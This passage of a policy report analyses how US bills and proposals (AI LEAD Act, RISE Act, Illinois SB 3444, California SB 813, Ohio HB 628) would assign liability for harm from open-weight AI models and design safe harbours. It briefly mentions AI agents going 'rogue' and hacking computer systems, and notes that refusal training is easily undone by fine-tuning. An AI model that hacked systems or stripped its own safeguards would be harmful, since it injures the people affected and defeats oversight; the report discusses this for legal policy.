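Amendments addressed part of the open-source objection. They limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance", and confined the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. They also replaced the 25% rule with a fixed threshold, under which a modifier became responsible if it spent more than $10 million on a sufficiently large amount of fine-tuning. Harvey's computing for Tenet cost roughly $1.1 million by the earlier estimate, so Moonshot would have remained responsible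 for Tenet if the law had covered Kimi K3. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

Asking the original and modified models the same question a thousand times comes much closer to measuring whether the modification caused the harm than a percentage or dollar figure does. But the developer learns the result only after someone has sued. A statute could lower the cost of such suits by letting a court dismiss the developer early if the plaintiff has no evidence that the original model makes the same mistake.

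### How the AI LEAD Act would treat open weights

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) mixes several of these rules. Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced it on 29 September 2025. Durbin said it would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

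The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court on four grounds:

- careless design
- inadequate instructions or warnings
- failure to match an express promise about the product
- a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse

Under the last ground, the developer is liable even if it took all possible care. The bill covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, so the client who missed a filing deadline because of Harvey Tenet could have a claim against Moonshot that would probably fail under ordinary negligence law. In many defamation cases, the First Amendment would still require proof of fault.

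The definition of a developer doesn't depend on size or commercial purpose, so it covers a student who trains a model and uploads it for others. The EU's product liability rules, by contrast, exclude non-commercial open-source software.

The cut-off for modified models would rarely protect an open-weight developer. It applies only to the strict liability claim, and only to harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if it alters the product's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Open-weight licences authorise modification, and developers expect people to fine-tune the weights. On the natural reading, turning a general model into a medical chatbot isn't a substantial modification, so the developer remains exposed to strict liability.

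The same wording could help the start-up that did the fine-tuning. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that a deployer is treated as a developer if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. The start-up may have done neither, so the patient's lawyer would instead have to argue that it is a developer because it designed and produced the chatbot. That argument should succeed, but clearer drafting would make it unnecessary.

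A developer could reduce its risk by listing the model's intended uses. Otherwise, a court would infer them from the developer's target market and how it distributed the model, and a general-purpose release on Hugging Face suggests almost any use. But a warning against medical use also shows that the developer anticipated that use. The developer also couldn't rely fully on the standard disclaimers in open-source licences, because the bill bars enforcement of terms that unreasonably limit liability.

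The bill *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* would also apply to lawsuits over conduct from before it became law. This would most burden developers with many past releases, such as Alibaba.

If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable" for the portion its own conduct caused. This wording is contradictory, because joint liability normally means paying for other people's portions too. In the $10 million example, the ambiguity could cost the developer $6 million.

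The Trump America AI Act, a 2026 draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn, repeats the AI LEAD Act's headings on developer and deployer liability. The draft would give both groups a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Proposals about AI agents

AI agents can take actions such as breaking into a computer system, which makes it harder to divide liability between developer and deployer. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called for legislation on such attacks. This put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers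 say*.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by US senators, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, to set different liability tests for operators and developers. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that operators would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

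An open-weight developer could meet a duty of reasonable care before release, but it can't guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place afterwards. A prosecutor could use Moonshot's hacking test of K3.1 Pro to show that the company knew what the model could do. Moonshot would point to the cyberattack material it had removed from the training data, and the court would have to decide whether this was enough. Refusal training alone would be a weaker defence because it is easy to undo.

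Criminal penalties would also affect people with too little money to be deterred by damages. They could make a reckless start-up more careful, but could equally frighten off volunteers who have no lawyer to tell them what a reasonable safeguard is.

A week later, on 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Unlike the senators' bill, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

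Supporters of strict liability want to close a gap in the law. Weil told Bloomberg that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it and "no one could be liable under current law". He had argued in 2024 that strict liability merely makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable.

That argument assumes that the developer earns enough from the model's benefits to cover the harm. Suppose an open-weight model is worth $100 million to its users, causes $5 million in expected harm and earns its developer $2 million. Strict liability would make the release unprofitable, although the public would be $95 million better off with it. A closed developer that charged users even a tenth of the model's value would still profit.

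The effect of a rule like Trahan's on open weights would depend heavily on who counts as an agent's developer. If the developer is the company that trained the underlying model, Moonshot would be liable for agents that strangers build from its weights. If the developer is the company that connected the model to tools and accounts, most of the liability would fall on the party that decides what the agent may do without human approval. The second definition fits the cheapest-cost-avoider principle better, except for dangerous abilities that only the original developer could have removed.

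### The White House position on third-party misuse

The White House took a more protective position in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of 20 March 2026. It recommended that Congress stop states from making developers pay for other people's "unlawful use" of their models, as Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* The framework only makes recommendations, so it doesn't itself change anyone's liability.

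If Congress adopted the rule, an open-weight developer would benefit most when a criminal used a modified copy. The rule would help the developer much less with the methotrexate error, because neither the patient nor the clinic was using the model unlawfully. A deployer's carelessness is harder to classify because it breaches a legal duty, but Congress might not have meant to include it in "unlawful use".

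Tran is mainly concerned that courts will struggle to separate a design failure from a third party's conduct, because a chatbot's answer depends on both its design and what the user types. She expects states to favour narrow duties, such as requiring a companion chatbot to respond properly to a suicidal user. Developers could more easily challenge broad duties to monitor how people use a model. Successful challenges would suit open-weight developers, but they might also stop states from imposing monitoring duties on closed developers, who can meet them.

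By autumn the administration was relying on liability instead of new safety rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best way to guarantee safety was for creators to be liable for what they build. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability laws to new regulation. But most existing injury law is state law, so the March recommendation would remove some of the liability Bessent wants to rely on.

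A House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would avoid part of this conflict. According to Hujber, it would override state laws on developing models but leave common-law remedies in place. People could then still bring ordinary negligence claims, including against open-weight developers.

### When the developer is abroad

Many American companies build on Chinese weights, so the original model's developer will often be hard to sue in an American court.

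A court first needs authority over the foreign company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-shearing machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the company there, because it had sold its machines through an American distributor without targeting New Jersey. Moonshot sells API access directly and has worked with American companies, so a court may well hear claims arising from those dealings. It would be less likely to hear a claim over a copy that a stranger downloaded. A federal law such as the AI LEAD Act would make authority easier to establish, because a federal court can sometimes consider a foreign company's contacts with the whole country.

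Winning may still not produce any money. Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments, so the victim would need to find assets elsewhere.

The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint a permanent resident of the United States to receive legal papers before it makes a product available there. A developer that didn't could not deploy the product in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. Moonshot could easily appoint someone, but a volunteer in Finland might not bother or might not know about the rule. Appointing an agent also wouldn't make it any easier to collect money from the developer.

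If only developers are liable, American ones such as Google and Nvidia bear a cost that their Chinese competitors largely avoid. This gives users a reason to switch to Chinese weights, and people injured by those models may receive no compensation. The AI LEAD Act is meant to prevent this by making the deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer.

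There is a good case for this rule. It gives victims a defendant they can sue, and it removes an advantage for foreign developers that is unrelated to safety. Because deployers choose which model to use, it also gives them a reason to test a foreign one before relying on it. Some states already have similar rules that can make shops liable for a defective product if nobody can sue the manufacturer.

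However, the rule also covers American developers that can't pay, which could increase market concentration. Suppose a clinic is choosing between models from Google and a small American start-up, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 million award through a defect. If the clinic uses Google's model, Google pays and the court dismisses the clinic from the case. If it uses the start-up's model and the start-up can't pay, the clinic has to. The start-up's model therefore costs each such customer up to $10,000 a year more in expected liability, even though it is just as safe. The same applies to weights from Moonshot or an anonymous volunteer.

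The bill also defines deployers broadly enough to include people who run a model for private use. Someone who uses Kimi on a home computer and harms a neighbour could, in theory, be liable for Moonshot's design. A better rule would limit this substitute liability to businesses and cap it for small ones. The rule could also exempt deployers who show that they tested the model for the use in question. The cap would leave some victims with less money, but the rule would not favour large developers as strongly.

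### Hosts and cloud providers

Hosting open weights covers at least three activities. Hugging Face stores files, ordinary cloud companies rent out computers, and Fireworks runs models and returns the answers. Some companies do more than one of these, so a law should assign liability by activity rather than by company.

Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes the traditional distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company isn't liable for what its customers say because it doesn't choose their words, while a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. A storage site is closer to the phone company. A company that runs a model fits neither description well, because it doesn't write the answers but its computers produce them.

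Courts have disagreed about a similar question, whether Amazon is liable for defective products that other sellers offer on its site. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery from a Hong Kong seller exploded and burned a customer. A California appeals court allowed a strict liability claim against Amazon, which had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result because Amazon had never owned the product.

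Hugging Face does less than Amazon did in either case. It usually takes no payment for an individual download, and it can't inspect every model thoroughly. Basic safety checks on the 151,448 models derived from Qwen would cost about $151 million, assuming $1,000 per model. Checking the 200 or so new ones each day would add roughly $70 million a year. If Hugging Face were liable for every defective model, it would probably keep models from well-known companies and remove most of the rest.

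A host could manage narrower duties. It can scan files for malicious code, show which model each file came from, and respond when someone reports a specific danger. Removing a reported model would at least reduce further downloads. Reports would need some supporting evidence, since a host liable for ignoring any complaint would have a strong incentive to remove harmless models.

A company that only rents out computers often doesn't know whether a customer is running a language model or forecasting the weather. To find out, it would have to inspect customers' private work, which many would refuse to allow. Holding the company liable makes sense mainly when it knows that a particular customer is using its machines to cause harm.

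Fireworks and similar companies know which model they are running, charge for its use and can keep logs. They would probably be deployers under the AI LEAD Act because they operate a model for other people. Fireworks could therefore have to pay for defects in a Chinese model whose developer was out of reach. Unlike a clinic, it could spread the cost of testing a popular model over thousands of customers. But a model with twenty customers might not earn enough to cover the test. Hosts would then drop the less popular models first, and some of the people using them would move to private computers, where no host could supervise them.

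## Designing a safe harbour that small developers can use

Dividing liability along the supply chain settles who pays, but a developer still can't know before a trial whether a jury will think it tested its model enough. A safe harbour reduces that uncertainty by protecting developers from some claims if they meet stated conditions. A 1998 US law protected suppliers of implant materials, such as DuPont, mainly by letting them get dismissed from lawsuits early.

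American legislators have proposed several safe harbours for AI since 2025. California enacted one of them in September 2026, but only after removing almost all its legal protection.

### What a safe harbour has to specify

Five terms determine what a safe harbour is worth to a developer:

- who qualifies, for example every developer or only those that train very large models
- what they have to do, such as publish test results or pass an audit
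- which claims the law bars, such as those of patients whose doctor relied on the model
- how a developer loses the protection, for instance by hiding a known fault
- what compliance achieves in court

Safe harbours vary in how much they protect a developer in court. The strongest form is immunity, which ends the case. An affirmative defence also defeats the claim, but the developer has to raise it and prove that it complied. Under a rebuttable presumption of due care, the court assumes the developer was careful unless the plaintiff produces evidence that it wasn't. In the weakest form, the jury hears about the developer's compliance and decides how much weight to give it.

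Suppose defending a lawsuit to the end costs $2 million, and immunity would let a developer get it dismissed for $200,000. A developer with a 5% chance of being sued each year would save an average of $90,000 a year. A ten-person team with a 1% chance would save $18,000. Even if that team would otherwise lose every case and all of its $2 million in assets, immunity would save it only another $20,000 a year. Joining the safe harbour would therefore save the team money only if meeting the conditions cost less than $38,000 a year. A presumption is worth less than immunity because the case could still go to trial.

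### Notice and takedown in copyright law

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a safe harbour for online services in American copyright law. A site that stores users' files owes no damages for infringing uploads if it registers a contact for complaints, closes the accounts of repeat infringers and promptly removes a file after a valid notice from the copyright owner. It can lose the protection if it already knew about the infringement or profited directly from infringement it could control. The uploader can object, and the site can then restore the file unless the owner sues. An express provision of the Act lets sites qualify without monitoring their users.

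These conditions are easy for a small site to meet. Registration costs $6 for three years, and an operator who gets a few notices a month can read each one. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) that many small services worked this way. Large ones processed notices automatically, and some added filters that the law didn't require. Smaller companies worried that such filters would become the norm. YouTube's filter, Content ID, had cost Google more than $100 million by 2018.

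Small companies that met the safe harbour's conditions still had to pay to prove it in court. Universal Music sued Veoh, a video start-up, in 2007. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the safe harbour protected Veoh, and an appeals court agreed in 2011, but by then Veoh had been bankrupt for more than a year. Its founder blamed the legal battles as well as the economy. Google could afford to spend seven years defending YouTube against similar claims by Viacom.

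The Act also encourages sites to remove too much, because a site loses little by deleting a disputed file and risks damages by keeping it. Urban and colleagues examined a sample from more than 108 million takedown requests, most of which went to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work named in the request, and nearly 30% were questionable in some way. These figures cover requests, so they don't show how many lawful files were removed.

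Hugging Face could follow a similar procedure for models because it controls the download page and the file. But a copyright takedown notice usually identifies one song or video, which the host can remove by itself. A model's false claim about an accountant isn't stored in a separate file, so Hugging Face would have to remove the whole model, even for people who use it to write spreadsheets. Someone could then upload the model again. A host can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

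Taking down a model does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, so a safe harbour that required the developer to delete those copies would protect no one who had published weights. A workable duty would cover only the developer's own servers, its download pages and the next version of the model, and would require the developer to publish a warning that people who modify or host the model could act on.

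### Protection in return for disclosure

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. The professional would remain liable for malpractice. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill on 12 June 2025.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment. The model card describes the training data sources, tests, performance, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including any hidden system prompt and the guidance given to human raters during training. The developer can redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explains each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's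 known failures.

The developer has 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If a team learns on 1 March that its model confuses weekly and daily doses, it has until 31 March to publish the fault. A patient harmed on 20 March because a doctor relied on the model can't sue the team. If the team hasn't published the fault by 10 April and another patient is harmed because of that, that patient can sue. Missing the deadline removes protection only for harm that the missing update causes, which is a proportionate penalty for a team with no compliance staff. A developer also loses protection if it acts recklessly or commits wilful misconduct, and the safe harbour doesn't block claims for fraud.

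An open-weight developer can do all this without watching users or controlling copies. But it may not know which professionals use its model, and the bill doesn't say whether a notice on the download page is enough. The definition of a model card is a bigger problem for small teams. The card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so if Google and OpenAI start publishing 300-page cards, a ten-person team's 20-page card may no longer qualify. A better rule would list the required contents.

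The protection is also narrow. It would cover Harvey Tenet's wrong filing deadline, because a lawyer was using the model for a client, but not the arthritis patient, who asked the clinic's chatbot herself.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that advised Lummis's office, tentatively endorsed the bill. But he objected that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much, according to VentureBeat (2025). The American Institute of Physics's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced.

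Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also offers developers protection from liability in exchange for disclosure, but only for disasters. It covers harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If the developer published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on its tests, it is liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

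A large open-weight developer could meet these conditions, because the protocol has to describe monitoring only where the developer itself deploys the model, and security only for weights it hasn't released. But the bill covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing to train, so almost no ten-person team would qualify.

The bill could even make small companies worse off. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a covered model, and someone uses the result to help cause a disaster. The start-up probably isn't a "developer" under the bill, because it didn't train the original model. The victims couldn't sue the large developer for carelessness, so they would sue the start-up, which could pay almost nothing.

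The threshold also means that a careless developer could be liable for an accident that injured 99 people but not for one that injured 100. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that requiring intent or recklessness sets the bar "very low" for companies, since people who engage in very dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". OpenAI supported it, while Anthropic opposed it and backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 after the bill missed a series of deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

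### Protection in return for certification

A legislature can instead ask an outside body to check the developer's work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to do this. Developers could choose a body, meet its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue them in tort over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if their chosen body found that they had stopped complying.

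Ball compares developers to electricity companies, which must pay for fires caused by badly maintained lines but not for what customers do with the power. The proposal therefore wouldn't bar the arthritis patient's claim, since neither she nor the clinic misused the model. It would help developers most when a criminal removes a model's safeguards.

Ball recognises that open-weight developers often can't monitor use, and suggests that certifiers could write separate standards for them. Separate standards would be essential, because one written for closed models would probably require logs and account closures. Ball also argues that any liability rule would amount to strict liability for open-weight developers, since a closed developer can always take more precautions. This overstates the problem, because a negligence court asks what the particular developer could reasonably have done. But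 a jury might still compare an open-weight developer with a closed one, and a separate standard would make that less likely.

California's SB 813 began as a version of this idea. The March 2025 version would have made certification an affirmative defence to claims for injury and property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that this would have protected careless deployers too. In its example, a company uses a certified self-driving system despite noticing serious faults, and a pedestrian is killed, but the family can't sue the company or the developer. The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that would cover only developers and that a plaintiff could rebut with evidence.

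The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its sponsor, Fathom, planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection. The version that became law on 9 September 2026 contains no presumption. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, which developers may choose to hire. In a lawsuit, an audit to the state's standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

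This adds little to existing law, since defendants could already show a jury that they had followed a good standard. It might also hurt small developers. Although the law doesn't make anyone liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard, a plaintiff could still argue under ordinary negligence law that a careful developer would have paid for an audit, as the large laboratories did.

Ohio's HB 628, a similar bill, keeps much stronger protection. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains that a verified model would create a presumption against liability for the risks the verifier had checked. To overcome it, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence of specific misconduct, such as recklessness or hiding a new risk from the verifier, and would have to show that it caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness wouldn't be enough, so the presumption comes close to immunity.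 The bill was still in a House committee in the spring, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects it to affect very few cases at first. Other states have been more cautious. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, as Fathom (2026) announced, and Connecticut's legislature later passed a voluntary pilot.

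Ohio's bill and the early versions of SB 813 make protection depend on whether the model was certified when the injury happened, which is a particular problem for open-weight developers. If a certifier withdraws its approval, a closed developer can switch the model off the same day, but an open-weight developer remains exposed to liability for every copy already downloaded. The Ohio verifier also has to withdraw approval if the developer doesn't carry out a prescribed correction, and an open-weight developer can't correct other people's copies. Legislators could solve this by making protection depend on whether the model was certified at release. The developer would then lose protection only by deceiving the certifier or failing to warn people about a fault it later discovered.

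*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) proposes a safe harbour specifically for open models. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, submitted the proposal to a federal agency in March 2024, and it isn't a bill. If a developer had its model tested and certified before release, the law would treat the developer as having met its duty of care and apply rules as lenient as those for traditional software.

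Testing before release suits open weights well, but Garcia and colleagues also expect certification to need periodic renewal, which would bring back the problem with downloaded copies. More seriously, a developer who didn't seek certification would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm, so a volunteer who couldn't afford the test would be worse off than under today's law.

### What a ten-person team would face

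Nobody has published prices for most of these schemes, so the costs in this table are rough estimates for a team that spends $2 million a year. The RISE Act figure assumes 300 hours of work on the first set of documents and 50 hours on each of four updates, at $100 an hour. The certification figure assumes that certifiers would expect documented procedures like those the EU's AI Act requires, which the European Commission forecast would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up.

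| Proposal | Can an open-weight developer comply? | First-year cost for the team | Does a modifier inherit protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Yes, if a download page counts as telling professionals | About $50,000 | No, it needs its own documents |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Yes | Irrelevant, as the team is almost certain not to qualify | Probably not |
| Ball's proposal | Only if certifiers write separate standards | $200,000 or more | Not stated |
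| California SB 813, as enacted | Yes, because audits are voluntary | Nothing without an audit | There is almost no protection to inherit |
| Ohio HB 628 | Doubtful if the verifier orders corrections after release | $200,000 or more | Apparently not, since verification covers a particular model |
| Public Knowledge's proposal | Yes for tests before release, doubtful for renewals | $200,000 or more, or strict liability without certification | Not stated |

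Real protection would be worth $38,000 a year to a team with a 1% chance of being sued, but every scheme that offers it costs at least that much in the first year. The RISE Act would cost close to $38,000 in the first year and about $20,000 a year after that. Certification would cost $200,000, a tenth of the team's budget, which makes sense only if the team expects frequent lawsuits or if hospitals and other customers insist on a certificate.

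### Extending protection to modified models

If modifiers automatically inherited a developer's protection, someone could remove a certified model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples and still be immune from liability. But if every modifier needed their own certificate, few of the volunteers who publish versions of Qwen could afford one.

The RISE Act treats anyone who modifies a model, or sells it under their own name, as a developer. A modifier therefore needs its own model card that describes the sources of the training data. A start-up that builds on Qwen knows what it added but can't describe Alibaba's data unless Alibaba has published the details. The bill should let modifiers refer to the original developer's card and document only their own changes.

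Certification could work in a similar way. If developers had to publish their safety tests along with the weights, a modifier could rerun them on its version for little more than the cost of computing. The start-up in the methotrexate example would then have seen the wrong schedule appear 210 times in a thousand instead of 3. A modifier whose version did no worse than the original could share the original's protection, and would need further tests only for new uses. Some modifiers would train their models to pass the published tests, so the certifier should keep a second set private.

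The original developer should keep its protection after someone else changes the model. Otherwise the safe harbour would fail when an open-weight developer most needs it.

### Incentives and compensation

The California committee's main objection to SB 813 was that immunity would remove the reason to be careful. Once a model was certified, the developer would gain little from looking for new dangers. Deployers would have a reason not to look for them, since they could lose the protection only through intentional misconduct.

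A safe harbour can lead developers with few assets to run tests they would otherwise skip. Under strict liability, a start-up with $20 million in assets would skip a $150,000 test that reduced its expected damages by only $100,000. If passing the test brought immunity, the start-up would avoid all $200,000 of its expected damages, so it would run the test.

A safe harbour works only if the law requires the right test. If a start-up could get the same immunity by publishing documents that cost $50,000 to prepare, it would publish them and skip the test. The RISE Act has this weakness because it requires a model card describing the tests a developer ran but doesn't specify which tests the developer must run.

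The committee's objection is stronger for large developers. Suppose a further precaution costs a closed lab $300,000 and prevents $400,000 in expected harm. The lab would take it if it were liable for the harm, but not if it were immune. Legislators could therefore give small developers immunity and large ones only a presumption, though any threshold gives some firms a reason to stay below it. Ball suggests reducing or removing the protection for the largest harms, such as those above $500 million, whereas SB 3444 does the reverse.

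People injured by a protected developer may also go without compensation. This is less serious under the RISE Act, because an injured patient can still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance. It is much more serious if the developer is the only defendant with money.

A compensation fund like the one for vaccines could pay these victims without a lawsuit. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about 85% of what the vaccine programme spends, compared with about half of the money awarded in tort cases.

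The money would have to come from companies that sell access to models, including hosts. A levy of 0.1% of sales would cost Fireworks about $1 million a year and would cost volunteers nothing. Closed developers could reasonably complain that they were paying for accidents with other people's weights. The fund would be too small for disasters. On $100 billion of sales, the levy would raise $100 million a year, enough to pay for ten awards as large as the arthritis patient's but only a tenth of the smallest property loss that SB 3444 covers.

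### Who certifies and who sets the standard

Private certifiers earn money from the developers they assess, so the California committee feared that they would compete by lowering their standards. Ball responds that the government could revoke a lax certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. That gives developers a reason to choose a strict certifier, but a large lab can investigate a certifier much more easily than a team of ten can. A small team could lose its protection because another of its certifier's customers had cheated. It would be fairer to let developers that complied honestly keep protection for past releases, but require them to find a new certifier for the next one.

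Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, also had an interest in its passage. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. These interests are a reason for the state to choose certifiers through open competition, though they don't make the idea wrong. California's final law lets certifiers charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result of the assessment.

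Large developers may also support standards they already meet. California has required them to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and SB 3444 would accept compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. OpenAI could therefore have gained protection in Illinois for work it already had to do in California.

By contrast, industry groups complained that the early version of SB 813 gave companies too little say. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a later draft that reserved one seat on a standards commission for a business with more than 100 workers and another for one with fewer. The final law dropped the commission. The agency may consult start-ups, but it has no duty to consult anyone who publishes open weights, so it could easily end up with standards that assume developers keep their models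 on their own servers.

Fees could vary with the size of the developer. Garcia and colleagues suggest adjusting rules according to whether a developer is commercial, how much computing power it has and how large the deploying company is. But an audit takes much the same work for a small company as for a large one, so someone else has to cover what a small company's reduced fee doesn't. If each audit cost $100,000 and a team with $2 million in revenue paid 0.5% of that revenue, the certifier would be $90,000 short. A lab with $20 billion in revenue could cover that shortfall for 11 such teams by paying an extra 0.005% of its revenue.

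The tests should depend on what the model can do. A ten-person team that publishes a model capable of breaking into company networks should have to run the same hacking tests as Moonshot, even if it pays a tenth of the fee.

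## Deciding whether open-weight models should be exempt

To use a safe harbour, a ten-person team has to test its model, publish documents or pay for an audit. An exemption has no such conditions, because the liability rule doesn't apply to the team if its model is open or if the team is small. This helps volunteers who can't afford an audit, but it also protects developers who took no care.

Legislators can exempt open-weight developers from regulatory duties, such as keeping records for an inspector, or from paying damages to injured people. The case for an exemption is much stronger for some duties than for damages.

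### Control after release

Supporters of an exemption first argue that developers can't control how released models are used. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in which companies defend open weights, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. A duty to monitor all use would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights.

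AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that closed developers can also comply more easily with export controls, licensing rules and unclear liability standards. The essay objects that ideas of reasonable care are based mainly on what closed developers already do.

The other main argument is about access and competition. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) made an early version of this argument. In the Nvidia letter, the signers argue that start-ups and universities can build on open weights without training a model or paying top prices, and that customers can change suppliers without losing what they have built. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that small teams lack the money to survive a lawsuit, so a blunt liability rule could strengthen incumbents.

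Opponents of an exemption reply that the developer had plenty of control until it chose to give it up. Nobel and colleagues point to a perverse result in current American law. A developer that publishes dangerous weights can argue that it could not have prevented the resulting harm, so the most irreversible kind of openness "may carry the least legal risk". Nobel and colleagues would rather penalise reckless releases and protect developers that publish their safety tests.

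The opponents' reply is a good argument against exempting open-weight developers from testing models before release, which any developer can do, but not against exempting them from monitoring or recalling downloaded copies.

### The history of immunity for charities

Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, objects to exempting open models from damages. His *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) argues that the idea rests on charitable immunity, a doctrine that American law has largely abandoned. *Tainted Source Code* (2025), his article about ordinary open-source software, traces the doctrine's history.

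Massachusetts first protected charities from injury claims in 1876, and about forty states eventually did the same. From the 1940s, most of them withdrew that protection. Judges reasoned that good works don't excuse a wrong and that victims need compensation. Charities could also buy liability insurance by then.

Legislators worried that the threat of lawsuits would stop people from donating food. California passed a law to protect donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one, but none gave donors complete immunity. A 1996 federal law protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm intentionally. Almost every state rules out strict liability for contaminated blood but still allows negligence claims.

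Choi would therefore apply negligence to people who donate code and to the sites that host it. A site might have to verify contributors' identities and scan for security flaws.

This is a good argument against complete immunity. A wrong methotrexate schedule does the same damage whether or not the model was free. But the food laws are partial exemptions, and under the federal one a donor who is merely careless usually isn't liable. Open-weight developers also have a harder time buying insurance than charity hospitals did. Supporters of an exemption can fairly use the same history to argue for protection from strict liability, or even from claims of ordinary carelessness.

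The food laws also show that fear of lawsuits can matter more than actual lawsuits. Choi cites a 2006 article that found no documented case against a food donor, before or after the federal law. Yet Walmart had held back from donating because it feared liability, and this helped persuade Congress to act.

The history of blood products, however, suggests that an exemption could slow the adoption of safety methods. Researchers developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma in the late 1960s, but producers didn't commonly use it until the early 1980s. One legal scholar whom Choi cites blames the laws protecting blood suppliers for slowing the adoption of safer techniques. Those laws still allowed negligence claims, so a full exemption would give AI developers even less reason to adopt a new safety method than blood suppliers had.

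### Whether open models weaken large companies

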